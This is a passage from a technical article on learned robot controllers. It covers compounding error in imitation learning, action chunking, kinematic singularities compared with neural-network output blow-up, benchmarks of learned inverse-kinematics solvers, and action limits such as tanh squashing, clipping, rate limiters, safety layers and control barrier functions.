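One formula, taken from earlier research, scored −150 on average in the pendulum task, almost the same as the deep network's −149. (Zero is the best possible score.) The team then changed only how the simulator calculates motion from one time step to the next. The formula's average fell to −703, while the deep network's was −138. The formula divides by the cosine of the pendulum's angle, which is zero when the pendulum is horizontal. When the pendulum is at rest just to either side of horizontal, the formula outputs an enormous torque, in opposite directions on the two sides. The simulator limits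 the torque to 2 in either direction, so the applied torque flips from 2 one way to 2 the other as the angle crosses horizontal.

The worst score in the pendulum search, −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, came from another formula, which the team had built without any division. A pendulum that hangs straight down without moving scores −π² per step, which gives the same total. In that position the formula returns zero torque, because each of its terms contains either the sine of the angle or the speed, and both are zero. No check for large or sudden actions would have detected this failure. A small push would probably have freed the pendulum, since near the bottom the formula pushes in the direction of motion, so this failure is easier to escape than the proven cycles.

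Deep networks did much better but could still fail. On the cart task with a shorter time step, the deep network averaged 761 points over 100 random tests, with a standard deviation of only 18. The search still found a trajectory that scored −396,075 on a scale that also penalises speed. Because the search could look for the worst starting state, the result shows that such failures exist but not how often a robot would meet one. Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness increases with the number of parameters, but two simple simulated systems are limited evidence for that.

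### Compounding error in imitation learning

A policy that copies demonstrations makes a small error at each step, and the errors carry the robot into states that the demonstrator never visited. Engineers call the resulting growth compounding error. The theoretical analysis in *SegDiff* (2026), a method for generating robot trajectories, treats it in much the same way as the one-number model. If e is the distance from the demonstrator's path, ε is the largest new error per step, and the loop multiplies existing errors by at most L, then

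e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε

With L = 0.5, the distance never exceeds 2ε, but after 100 steps it can reach 100ε with L = 1 and about 2,600ε with L = 1.05.

It would seem that a robot that settles by itself should be safe from exponential growth. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that it isn't always. They consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both without control and under the demonstrator's control. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each. For some such problems, a learner can bring its error on the demonstrator's states down to a small number εₙ, up to a constant factor. Yet for every learning method that returns a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family gives an expected error in use of at least

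C · min{1.05ᴴ · εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on n or H, L limits the slope of the policy, and M limits how quickly the slope changes. Over 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 Hz, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. Over 200 steps it is about 17,000, and the second term may then set the limit.

In this theorem, a simple policy uses only the current state, has a smooth average action, and adds the same kind of randomness, if any, in every state. The theorem also assumes that the learner doesn't know the equations of motion and can't practise on the robot or ask the demonstrator for more help. It covers every learning method that meets these conditions, including reinforcement learning from recorded data. Limiting the steepness of the network wouldn't prevent the growth, because the theorem already assumes a smooth policy.

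The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of the paper's parameter, they are

System A: x₁ → 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁, x₂ → −0.75x₁ + u₂

System B: x₁ → −0.875x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁, x₂ → u₂

where each arrow gives the next state. With no action at all, both systems settle to zero. In these demonstrations x₁ starts at zero, and in both systems the demonstrator chooses u₁ = −0.75x₂ and u₂ = 0, which brings the state to zero in one step. The learner can copy that response, but it has no data on how to respond to x₁. Say it adds a·x₁ to u₁. Then x₁ gets multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a in system A and by −0.875 + a in system B. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which gives factors of 1.1875 and −1.1875. An initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in 40 steps, whichever system the learner is in. Copying the demonstrator has cancelled the effect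 of x₂ on x₁, and in system A that effect was what kept the uncontrolled state from running away.

In the paper's simulations of such a system, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in use rose, so engineers can miss the problem. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy that chose one action at a time, because random errors don't build on one another and the system settles by itself.

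Another theorem in the paper gives a harsher result for robots that don't settle by themselves. The growth is 2ᴴ, up to a cap, for any policy, including those with memory. The theorem requires a system with many state variables (at least 43 for 100 steps). Again, it proves only that such problems exist, so a balancing robot need not behave like the worst case.

### Remedies and what robots have shown

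Simchowitz and colleagues describe two remedies. The first is more varied data. If the demonstrator's states are spread widely enough in every direction and the demonstrator's control is stable, ordinary imitation of the recorded actions suffices, and the bound on the error in use has no exponential factor. The second is a policy that isn't simple. In one version of the problem, the state x is a single number that gets multiplied by either 1.2 or −1.2, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy with memory can work out the sign from the first response and then cancel the motion. A policy without memory can also succeed if its response switches more and more rapidly as x approaches zero. This makes the response extremely steep, and sensor noise would make such a policy hard to use on a real robot.

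Action chunking is a more practical option. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot executes several before the policy receives a new observation. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of 4 or 8 actions avoided the exponential growth. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent this growth if the robot settles by itself. The policy can't respond to its own errors during a chunk, so the robot's natural stability has time to shrink them.

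A robot arm that follows position targets usually meets this condition because its low-level controller pulls each joint toward the target, but a humanoid that balances using torque commands doesn't. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to some of the demonstrator's actions as the robot carries them out, so that the recordings include small deviations and the demonstrator's corrections. In simulated running tasks, this worked about as well as, or better than, methods that repeatedly run the learned policy and ask the demonstrator what the policy should have done.

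A drawback of long chunks is that the robot can't react while it carries one out. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a comparison of four policies on a low-cost arm, also notes that action errors grow with distance into the future.

Zeng and colleagues doubt that compounding error is the main reason chunks help. Human demonstrators pause, repeat an alignment or follow a plan they made earlier. A policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no record of how long a pause has lasted or which plan it is following. A chunk commits it to one course of action. To test this explanation, the team trained policies on a simulated furniture-assembly task with a scripted demonstrator that used only the current and previous states. With at least 200 demonstrations, policies worked best when they acted on a new observation at every step. When the script also included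 pauses and hidden plans, chunks helped again.

Compounding error did matter with only 100 demonstrations, where even the policies trained on the simpler script did best with chunks of four actions. But three rounds of added corrections, 40 per round, hardly changed the best chunk length. Zhang and colleagues had found long chunks useful even with a demonstrator that needed no memory, which Zeng and colleagues suggest may be due to the small dataset or the demonstrator's 70% success rate. The two accounts could both be right, and the amount of data may determine which effect is larger on a given task.

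Zeng and colleagues also tested real two-armed robots, which had to shake a single pill out of a bottle and slide a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag. They ran 20 trials for each setting. When the policy received 8 frames of history instead of 2, the best chunk length fell from 8 actions to 2, and the success rate rose. The longer history therefore let the robots react faster without losing track of what they were doing. The trials did not measure how quickly errors grew from step to step, so the evidence for exponential growth still comes from theory and simulation.

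## How learned controllers and analytic singularities compare

An elbow motor can receive a command for 20 rad/s because the arm is almost straight, or because a policy has extrapolated from a bad sensor reading. The number is the same, but its cause, its rate of growth and its remedy are different:

| | Arm near a kinematic singularity | Policy on an OOD or degenerate input |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Geometry of the arm | Training data, type of layers, arithmetic before and after the network |
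| Location | Computable from the link lengths and joint axes | Mostly unknown, though engineers can find constant signals and zero divisors by inspection |
| Growth | Like 1/σ as the arm nears one configuration | With ReLU layers, roughly in proportion to the distance from the data |
| Warning signal | Smallest singular value, condition number or manipulability | Only estimates of how unfamiliar the input is |
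| Repair | Damping, joint-speed limits, a different path | More varied data, safer statistics, limits on the network or the action |

A robot can reach a singularity more easily than it can trigger blow-up in a learned controller. On the two-link arm, straightening the elbow by about five degrees raised the required rate from 2 to 20 rad/s, and any long reach can include such a change. The tilt-correcting ReLU network outputs 21.4 at x = 10, which is ten times the training range, and x must reach 87 before the output grows another tenfold. Normal movement rarely produces inputs that large, but a wrong unit, a broken sensor or a tiny σ in the normaliser can.

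The arm's smallest singular value falls as the arm approaches a singularity, so a controller can calculate it from the joint readings and react before the joint speeds become dangerous. The closest equivalent for a network is the slope of its output, which software can calculate exactly at almost any input. The slope is a poor warning sign because it can stay constant while the output grows. In the tilt example, the slope is 2.5 at x = 1 and still 2.5 at x = 1,000, where the output is about 2,500.

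Engineers can also find an arm's singular configurations by geometric analysis before it moves, and Müller's method for escaping from them depends on this. A similar analysis of a ReLU network would have to list all its linear regions, and even a modest network can have far too many to inspect.

Near full stretch, the elbow would need to turn at 20 rad/s to follow the commanded hand velocity, so that output is correct and the remedy is to reduce the commanded velocity. The network's output of 21.4 doesn't solve any equation relating joint speed to hand velocity, and scaling it down leaves the sign wrong.

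### Where a true pole can come from

A pole is a point near which a function grows without limit, as 1/x does near x = 0. The exact inverse for the two-link arm has a pole at an elbow angle of zero, even though the angle and the commanded hand velocity are both finite.

An ordinary network with finite weights can't have a pole. Its layers are all continuous functions, so, by the same argument that gave the layer norm's bound, its output has a largest value on any closed and bounded set of inputs. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, the limit is easy to write down:

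|f(x)| ≤ ‖W₂‖(‖W₁‖‖x‖ + ‖b₁‖) + |b₂|

Here W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are the biases, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. If the two norms are 3 and 2, the biases are zero and the input vector has a length of at most 5, the output's length can't exceed 30. The argument also covers attention layers and layer norms with a positive ε, because they are continuous.

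The limit may still be far above what a robot can safely do, and it holds only while the inputs stay within the chosen set.

A controller can have a pole only if it divides by something that can reach zero while the robot runs. The pendulum formula does this when it divides by the cosine of the angle. Input features can do it too. For example, time to contact is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. At a distance of half a metre and a closing speed of 0.001 m/s, it is 500 seconds, and it goes to infinity as the closing speed falls to zero.

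The normaliser is a borderline case. After training, its σ is fixed, and (x − μ)/(σ + ε) is a straight line in x. The line can be extremely steep, but it has no pole as long as ε is positive. If σ and ε are both zero, the result is infinite for every reading except μ, where it is NaN.

The training objective can also contain a pole. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee discuss reinforcement learning with a penalty of β/w, where w is the manipulability and β is a constant. The penalty keeps the arm away from singularities, but it is infinite at a singularity, where w = 0, so implementations clip it or apply a penalty only when w falls below a minimum.

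A network trained to copy the exact inverse would replace the pole with a steep slope. For a pull of 0.1 m/s toward the shoulder, the correct elbow rate is 20 rad/s at an elbow angle of 0.01 radian and −20 rad/s at −0.01 radian, because the elbow can bend either way. A continuous function that fits both values must pass through zero between them, with a slope of at least 2,000 rad/s per radian somewhere. DLS also gives zero at the singularity, but a formula determines its response nearby, while the network's response there depends on how it learned to interpolate between training examples.

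### Damping and the ε in a normaliser

The λ in damped least squares and the ε in a normaliser both protect a division by a small σ, and both put a limit on the gain. They behave very differently when σ is close to zero. With λ and ε both set to 0.04, the gains are:

| σ | No protection, 1/σ | DLS, σ/(σ² + λ²) | Normaliser, 1/(σ + ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
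| 0.004 | 250 | 2.5 | 22.7 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 25 |

Damped least squares balances tracking error against joint speed, so it suppresses motion in directions where the arm can hardly move. The normaliser makes no such trade-off, and its gain is greatest for signals that never varied in training, which are the ones the training data gives the least information about. The slope of a layer norm also peaks at the degenerate point.

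Another difference between the two σs is that the Jacobian's singular value changes as the arm moves, and DLS responds to it at every step. The normaliser's σ stays fixed, however unusual the readings become.

In practice, the constants also differ greatly in size. The experiments on the ABB arm used damping of up to 0.04, while a normaliser's ε can be 10⁻⁸, which allows a gain of 100 million.

An engineer could give a normaliser the DLS form, z = σ(x − μ)/(σ² + ε²). With ε = 0.01, the waist joint with a σ of 0.001 would have a gain of 9.9 instead of about 1,000, and a shift of 0.05 radian would become 0.5 instead of 50. A signal that was constant in the training data would have no effect. However, the joint's normal movements would reach the network at about 1% of their usual strength.

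Some solvers let a network choose λ for each configuration, which can bring back the danger that λ is there to prevent. The peak gain of DLS is 1/(2λ), so a network that let λ fall to 0.001 would permit a gain of 500. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee recommend the form

λ = λ_min + ln(1 + eᵍ)

where g is the network's output. The logarithm is positive for every finite g, so λ can't fall below λ_min even on an unfamiliar input.

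### Policies that command the hand

An arm's geometry is the same whether a hand-written controller or a learned policy drives it. If the policy outputs hand motion, an IK solver still has to convert it into joint motion, and that conversion can turn an ordinary action into an extreme one. In a familiar scene, the policy might correctly command 0.1 m/s toward the shoulder, and the solver would still command 20 rad/s at the elbow of the nearly straight two-link arm. Checking the policy's inputs or outputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because both are ordinary.

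The excesses from the policy and the singularity multiply. If a bad input makes the same policy command 1 m/s, the exact inverse produces an elbow speed of 200 rad/s. DLS with λ = 0.04 would limit the overall joint speed to 12.5 rad/s at any configuration, but the limit for the normal command is 1.25 rad/s. Damping therefore passes on the policy's full tenfold error.

The solver that converts a policy's hand-motion commands into joint motion may be basic. MoveIt Servo, a software package that executes streams of such commands, used the inverse of the Jacobian until an update added other solvers, according to *MoveIt Servo Inverse Kinematics Improvements*. Other policies avoid this conversion by commanding the joints directly. For example, the π₀.₅ policy outputs joint velocities on the DROID setup, according to *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), which describes a model for predicting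 the results of robot actions.

In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, hand actions did much worse than joint actions on a real seven-joint Franka Panda arm. All four types of policy had picked up the block in 98% to 100% of simulated trials. On the real arm, policies that commanded joint steps or joint velocities succeeded in every trial. Policies that commanded small steps of the hand succeeded in 5 of 12 trials, and those that commanded hand velocity never succeeded. They often drifted into unstable configurations or left the workspace.

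The software for the hand-velocity policies could produce large commands. It found joint angles for a target pose, subtracted the current angles and divided the difference by the 0.04-second cycle time. If the solver switched to another solution one radian away, the command would be 25 rad/s.

It is unclear whether this happened. The paper lists singularities as one possible cause, along with wrong link dimensions, friction and delays, but reports no condition numbers. The block was well inside the arm's workspace. The median jerk, a measure of how abruptly the acceleration changes, was 25 m/s³ for the hand-velocity policies and 53 m/s³ for the joint-step policies that always succeeded. If the hand-velocity policies had often made violent jumps, their median would probably have been the higher one, though a median can hide a rare spike. The settings also differed, because on the real arm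 the team reduced the hand steps to 40% of their simulated size but made the joint steps slightly larger. The study is good evidence that hand actions transferred badly on this setup, but weak evidence that singularities were the cause.

A much larger study by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026), found a smaller gap. They trained more than 500 models by imitation and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. Averaged over their robots and a simulator, models that output joint actions scored 1.3 to 7.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than models that output hand poses, depending on the type of model and whether actions were absolute or relative. Hand poses did better when one model controlled two kinds of arm, and when the team adapted a model already trained on other robots.

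Feng and colleagues name singularities as a drawback of hand-pose actions, but they scored task progress and did not isolate the effect of the inverse kinematics (IK) solver. The gap in task progress can't all be due to singularities, because it depended heavily on the model even though every hand-pose policy needed IK.

### Networks that output joint angles

A network can also replace the solver and output joint angles directly. Its output is then finite at a singularity, but the angles may be wrong.

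One reason is the averaging that also steers a policy into the post. Suppose the two-link arm has to reach a point 1 metre in front of the shoulder. It can do so with the shoulder at −60 degrees and the elbow at 120, or with the shoulder at 60 and the elbow at −120. If both solutions are equally common in the training data, they average to zero for both joints, which points the arm straight ahead and puts the hand 1 metre beyond the target. This pose is also the arm's singularity, where the two families of solutions meet. *Generative Graphical Inverse Kinematics* (GGIK, 2022) credits Jordan and Rumelhart with showing that such averaging is a major obstacle to learned IK.

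Newer solvers draw one solution from a learned distribution. *Neural Inverse Kinematics* (Bensadoun, Gur and colleagues, 2022) samples the joint angles one after another, so the elbow angle can suit the shoulder angle already chosen. *IKFlow* (Ames, Morgan and Konidaris, 2021) transforms random numbers into sets of joint angles and produces 100 solutions for the Panda in about 6 milliseconds.

Sampling avoids averaging solutions but can create jumps. If a solver picks one solution for the two-link arm and the other 50 milliseconds later, the elbow has to turn 240 degrees at 84 rad/s, even though both solutions are correct and neither is large. A controller therefore has to choose solutions close to the arm's current position.

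Near a singularity, the correct angles also change sharply. Moving the target in by 1 mm from full stretch changes the elbow angle from zero to 0.063 radian. The curve's slope is infinite at full stretch, so a network with a finite slope can only approximate it. The hand's error depends on how the joint errors combine. At full stretch, an elbow error of 0.05 radian moves the hand 50 mm sideways, but if the shoulder is also off by 0.025 radian in the other direction, the hand misses by only 0.6 mm.

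### The 2026 benchmark on a Franka Panda

Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee compared 12 solvers on a computer model of the Panda: five classical, four learned, and three that used a learned solver's answer as the starting point for DLS. A solver succeeded if the hand ended up less than 1 mm from the target. All five classical solvers succeeded on every target in the main test. For the learned solvers, the paper reports:

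| Learned solver | Success alone | Success after DLS refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0% | 100% |
| IKFlow | 58.6% | 100% |
| CycleIK | 0% | 98.6% |
| GGIK | 0% | 100% |

(The refined version of IKFlow is not one of the 12 listed solvers and appears only in a separate comparison.)

The paper concludes that learned solvers fail near singularities and that classical refinement corrects these failures. Testing the first conclusion requires targets near a singularity, and the benchmark has almost none. Only 15 of the 500 targets had a condition number of 20 or more, and the largest condition number was about 58. On the two-link arm, that value corresponds to an elbow bent by 5 degrees, where the exact inverse turns a hand speed of 0.1 m/s into an elbow rate of about 2.3 rad/s.

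The test scored only the hand's position, not its orientation. The targets labelled near-singular came from configurations with one wrist joint angle close to zero. These configurations make some rotations of the hand difficult but hardly affect its position, so the position-only problem was still well-conditioned. The paper states this limitation and leaves full-pose tests to later work.

In another test, the elbow joint moved through 300 positions, and the ratio of joint speed to hand speed stayed below 1.03 for every solver. By comparison, the ratio for the exact inverse is about 220 on the two-link arm with the elbow at 0.01 radian. The plain pseudoinverse, which has no damping, also matched damped least squares (DLS) on every target. Their results should have differed if the test had reached a singularity.

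Factors other than singularities could explain the results for learned solvers. The plain network missed the 1 mm mark even on easy targets, with a mean error of 7 mm for condition numbers below 5 and 15 mm between 5 and 20. The increase fits the claim that singularities make learning harder, but because the network failed everywhere, its results can't show where singularities start to matter. The network also trained on only 20,000 examples, compared with 2.5 million for IKFlow.

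IKFlow's success rate fell from 63% on targets like those in its training to 33% on the near-singular targets. The near-singular targets were well-conditioned for position, so the drop may be due to unfamiliar data rather than the singularity. But IKFlow's original version works with full poses, which a wrist singularity does affect, so the benchmark can't separate the two causes.

The 1 mm threshold is also strict for a solver of this kind. Ames and colleagues report mean errors of 7.72 mm and 2.81 degrees on the Panda. They rank accuracy below variety and speed, their other two requirements, because a numerical solver can quickly refine an approximate answer. *CycleIK* (2023) notes that an earlier solver based on similar methods had errors of centimetres and needed refinement with the Jacobian.

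In the benchmark, DLS converged from initial errors as large as 207 mm, though half were below 7.4 mm. The runs that failed after starting from CycleIK's guesses began only 5 to 40 mm from the target, so a close start doesn't guarantee success.

DLS also solved every target without a learned guess, so "rescue" overstates what the learned solvers gained. The plain network's guesses reduced the average number of iterations from 11.1 to 3.4 but raised the total time from 0.16 to 0.30 milliseconds. With GGIK's guesses, the total time was 119 milliseconds, and success fell to 93% on the near-singular targets. Learned guesses may be more useful where a solver has to choose among many solutions, for example to avoid obstacles.

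The paper also states that the standard deviation of IKFlow's solutions drops from 2.3 radians at condition numbers below 5 to 0.4 radians above 100. Its main test can't support the second figure because the paper reports no targets with condition numbers above 100. The benchmark measures how accurately solvers reach mostly easy positions, not blow-up at a singularity.

### Joint jumps in a closed loop

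*MimicIK* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured joint jumps more directly, on a six-joint AIRBOT arm that receives 20 commands a second. An unconstrained pseudoinverse solver had a mean hand error of only 0.005 mm on recorded data. But on three long trajectories near singularities, it at one point commanded a joint movement of 243.6 radians in a single step, or nearly 39 turns in 50 milliseconds.

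The paper describes this as a switch between solutions. A switch alone should need no more than about one turn of a joint, so most of the 39 turns probably come from dividing by a singular value close to zero. Even after subtracting the whole turns, 1.4 radians remain, almost three times the 0.5 radians per step at which the arm's motor controllers trigger an emergency stop.

MimicIK is a learned solver that takes the current joint angles and a target pose and outputs a change in the angles. Its largest step on these trajectories was 0.12 radians. It tracks the hand less accurately, with a mean error of 4.65 mm in ordinary tests. Its training data included about 400 demonstrations in which people guided the arm out of singular positions, so such positions were not entirely outside its training distribution.

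A plain network trained for the same job failed differently. Yang and colleagues used each prediction as the next step's joint reading, and the output became NaN after about 310 to 333 steps, or 16 seconds. A network without a pole can do this because the feedback keeps increasing the size of its input. If an error of 0.001 radian grew by 35% per step, it would exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 320 steps. On a real arm, the encoders would measure the actual joint positions, so the readings couldn't grow without limit, but the motors would still receive the excessive commands.

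Yang and colleagues attribute MimicIK's stability to what it learned from human motion. The architecture could also explain it, because MimicIK uses layer norms and the paper doesn't test their effect separately. The evidence for smoothness is also weaker than it looks. In the main results, the "spike rate" for every learned solver equals 100% minus the share of answers within 10 mm, so it gives no information beyond accuracy. The separate measurements of joint steps are more informative, but they come from three trajectories in a company's own preprint. The paper also doesn't report the largest joint step for the damped solver it tested, which would have been the fairer comparison.

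## Limits placed on the action

Limits between the network and the motor can reduce an excessive command. Engineers can limit an action's size, its change from one step to the next, or its predicted effect on the robot, and some robots' drives enforce their own limits. None of these limits requires knowing why the network's output is large.

### Squashing with tanh

Many policies pass each of the network's final values through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and then stretch the result to the permitted range. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the standard form, which for a final value z is

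a = (a_max − a_min)/2 · tanh(z) + (a_max + a_min)/2

The action stays between a_min and a_max for any z except NaN, which passes through. With limits of ±2 rad/s on a joint velocity, the formula reduces to 2·tanh(z):

| Final value z | Command (rad/s) | Slope of tanh at z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |
| 21.4 | 2.00 | 10⁻¹⁸ |

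The last row uses the tilt network's output at x = 10. At x = 20, z would be 46.4, but the command would still be 2 rad/s. A log of the commands would show a joint turning steadily at 115 degrees per second, with no sign that z was far out of range. Logging z as well would reveal the fault.

An alarm triggered by full-scale commands is a poor way to detect blow-up, because policies also give such commands in normal use. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined a policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that 46.4% of its values before tanh squashing were in the region where the slope of tanh is below 0.05, which corresponds to commands above 97% of full scale.

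SAC trains a second network, the critic, to score actions, and adjusts z to raise the score. The chain rule multiplies each adjustment by the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(z). Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, puts this factor at 0.19 when the action is at 90% of full scale and 0.02 at 99%. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 9, and the computed slope is then zero. If a policy saturates in some situation, the policy may therefore learn very little from adding that situation to the training data.

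*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) reports that tanh inputs in one flight controller reached between 7.5 and 10, which saturates the output, and calls this saturation irreversible. The saturated controller also reacted aggressively to small tracking errors. Large weights could explain both behaviors. For example, tanh(100x) is close to ±1 for almost every x, but it swings from −0.995 to 0.995 as x moves from −0.03 to 0.03.

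Restoring the lost training signal can make a policy perform worse. Shamass trained SAC to bring a simulated cart to rest as fast as possible, a task for which bang-bang control is best. Ordinary SAC scored −31.6, close to the best possible −30.3. After he added a term that bypassed the slope of tanh, the policy used at least 90% of full thrust in 99% of steps, but it no longer switched direction when it should have and scored −195.5. This is one researcher's result on a very simple task, though he repeated it with ten random seeds. A penalty on z² during training would discourage huge values more directly, because its gradient grows with z.

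### Clipping each joint or scaling the whole action

The controller can instead clip the command for each joint:

aᵢ = max(−L, min(L, uᵢ))

Clipping limits uᵢ, the network's output for joint i, to the range from −L to L. This guarantees the same range as tanh without compressing ordinary actions, but clipping each joint separately can change the direction of the motion. For example, if the policy outputs joint velocities of (8, 2, 0) rad/s and L is 2 rad/s, clipping gives (2, 2, 0) rad/s, which turns the direction in the plane of the first two joints from 14 degrees to 45 degrees.

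The alternative is to multiply the whole vector by one factor, the largest that brings every joint within its limit:

s = min(1, L/|u₁|, L/|u₂|, …)

In this case s is 0.25 and the result is (2, 0.5, 0), which still points at 14 degrees.

Clipping each joint's speed separately can change the hand's direction dangerously. To pull the hand toward the shoulder at 0.1 m/s with the elbow at 0.01 radian, the two-link arm needs 20 rad/s at the elbow and −10 rad/s at the shoulder. Clipping each joint to 2 rad/s gives 2 and −2, which swings the hand sideways at 2 m/s, twenty times the commanded speed. Scaling both speeds by the same factor gives 2 and −1, which moves the hand in the commanded direction at 10 mm/s and matches the quadratic program's solution.

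Scaling has a weakness of its own when only one joint's output is wrong:

| Network output (rad/s) | Each joint clipped | Whole vector scaled |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) |
| (200, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0.02, 0) |
| (∞, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (NaN, 0, 0) |

In the second row, a fault in the first joint has almost stopped the second. If the first joint were in a humanoid's arm and the second were an ankle correcting the robot's balance, the bad arm value could make the robot fall. Scaling suits an arm whose joints work together to follow a path, but clipping each joint separately is safer when the joints do separate jobs.

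Clipping can also interfere with training. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) favors tanh over clipping because a clip has zero slope beyond its limits, so actions there give the policy no training signal. This problem affects algorithms such as SAC, which differentiate through the action, but not those that adjust the probability of the action sampled before clipping. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* reports that some of its policies often failed to train without tanh because so many of their actions landed on the limits.

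### Limits on the rate of change

A rate limiter compares each new command with the previous one and allows only a certain change:

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + clip(uₜ − aₜ₋₁, −rΔt, rΔt)

where r is the largest permitted rate and Δt the time step. In Franka Robotics' *Program Listing for File rate_limiting.h*, part of the software for the company's robot arms, the time step is 1 millisecond and joint acceleration may not exceed 10 rad/s². A joint's velocity command can therefore change by only 0.01 rad/s per step.

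Rate limits work well against a policy that is too steep. If its velocity command flips between −2 and 2 rad/s every 20 milliseconds, the limiter lets the command change by only 0.2 rad/s before the next flip, so the joint trembles slightly instead of thrashing. But a wrong command that persists still gets through and reaches 2 rad/s after 0.2 seconds.

The limiter slows correct commands as much as faulty ones. A joint moving at 2 rad/s needs 0.2 seconds to stop and travels another 0.2 radian in that time. For a robot that has to balance, such a delay can make a good policy unstable. In the one-number model of a falling robot, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the policy u = −0.7x brings x back toward zero from any starting value. If u starts at zero and can change by at most 0.1 per step, the robot still recovers from x = 1, after overshooting to −0.45. From x = 2, the correction builds up too slowly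 and then can't reverse in time when x changes sign. After 20 steps, x is −9.4 and still moving away from zero.

A limiter also depends on an accurate record of the last command. Franka Robotics' *Function franka::limitRate* takes the last commanded velocities and accelerations as inputs. If the software restarted and set these to zero while a joint was moving at 2 rad/s, the limiter would hold the next command close to zero, causing the kind of jump it is supposed to prevent.

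### A safety layer with a learned model

Other limits depend on what the action would do to the robot. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced an influential early version called a safety layer. It watches a measured quantity c, such as a position or a temperature, that has to stay below a limit C. A small neural network g reads the robot's state s and estimates how strongly each component of the action a will change c by the next step:

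c(next) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

If μ is the action from the policy, the safety layer looks for the closest action to μ for which the predicted c is no more than C. Because the prediction is linear in a, the answer takes only a few arithmetic operations:

a* = μ − λg, where λ = max(0, (g · μ + c − C)/(g · g))

Suppose a robot is 0.85 metres along a corridor and must not pass 0.9. The action is a forward and a sideways velocity, held for 0.1 seconds, so g = (0.1, 0). If the policy outputs (1, 0.3) m/s, the predicted position is 0.95 metres, λ is 5 and the corrected action is (0.5, 0.3) m/s. If the forward output blows up to 20 m/s, the corrected action is the same. But an output of (0, 20) m/s passes unchanged, because the example sets no limit on sideways motion.

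The formula assumes that at most one constraint needs correction at a time. In a corner with two walls, it corrects only for the constraint with the larger λ and may leave the other violated. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their tests.

The safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving a walled region. The network g had only ten hidden units and trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the layer, the learning policy never crossed a boundary in any of ten runs per task. Penalising the policy for coming close to the walls left many violations. The layer began correcting actions some distance from each wall, which gave the ball or spaceship room to slow down.

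The random actions had already covered the region in which the policy later moved, so these results are weak evidence of how the layer performs in unfamiliar states. Suppose that on a new surface g outputs 0.02 when the correct value is 0.1. The layer predicts that the robot will stop at 0.87 metre and allows the forward velocity of 1 m/s, but the robot stops at 0.95 metre. Accuracy on recorded data is also an unreliable check. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each episode, g predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked less well.

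The safety layer can itself cause output blow-up because it divides by the size of g. If the robot is at 0.92 metre and the policy outputs zero, the layer has to push it back by 0.02 metre. With g = 0.1 the correction is −0.2 m/s, but an erroneous g of 0.001 makes it −20 m/s. A clip therefore has to follow the safety layer as well, although it may reduce a correction that the robot needs.

More recent filters that learn from camera images have the same weakness. They can confidently judge a risky unfamiliar situation to be safe, as Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*.

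### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) is positive when the robot's state x is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter limits how fast h may fall. For a robot that takes velocity commands, *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) writes it as a quadratic program, the same kind of calculation that imposes joint limits in inverse kinematics:

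minimise (u − r)ᵀP(u − r) subject to ∇h(x) · u ≥ −αh(x)

Here r is the requested command, u is the command sent, P is a weight matrix, and α is a constant that sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary.

If h is the distance d to a wall, the constraint limits the robot's approach speed to αd. With α = 2 per second, the limit is 1 m/s at half a metre and 0.1 m/s at 5 centimetres. If the policy requests 20 m/s at half a metre, the constraint reduces it to 1 m/s. Because the permitted speed shrinks with the distance, the robot never reaches the wall, whatever the policy outputs.

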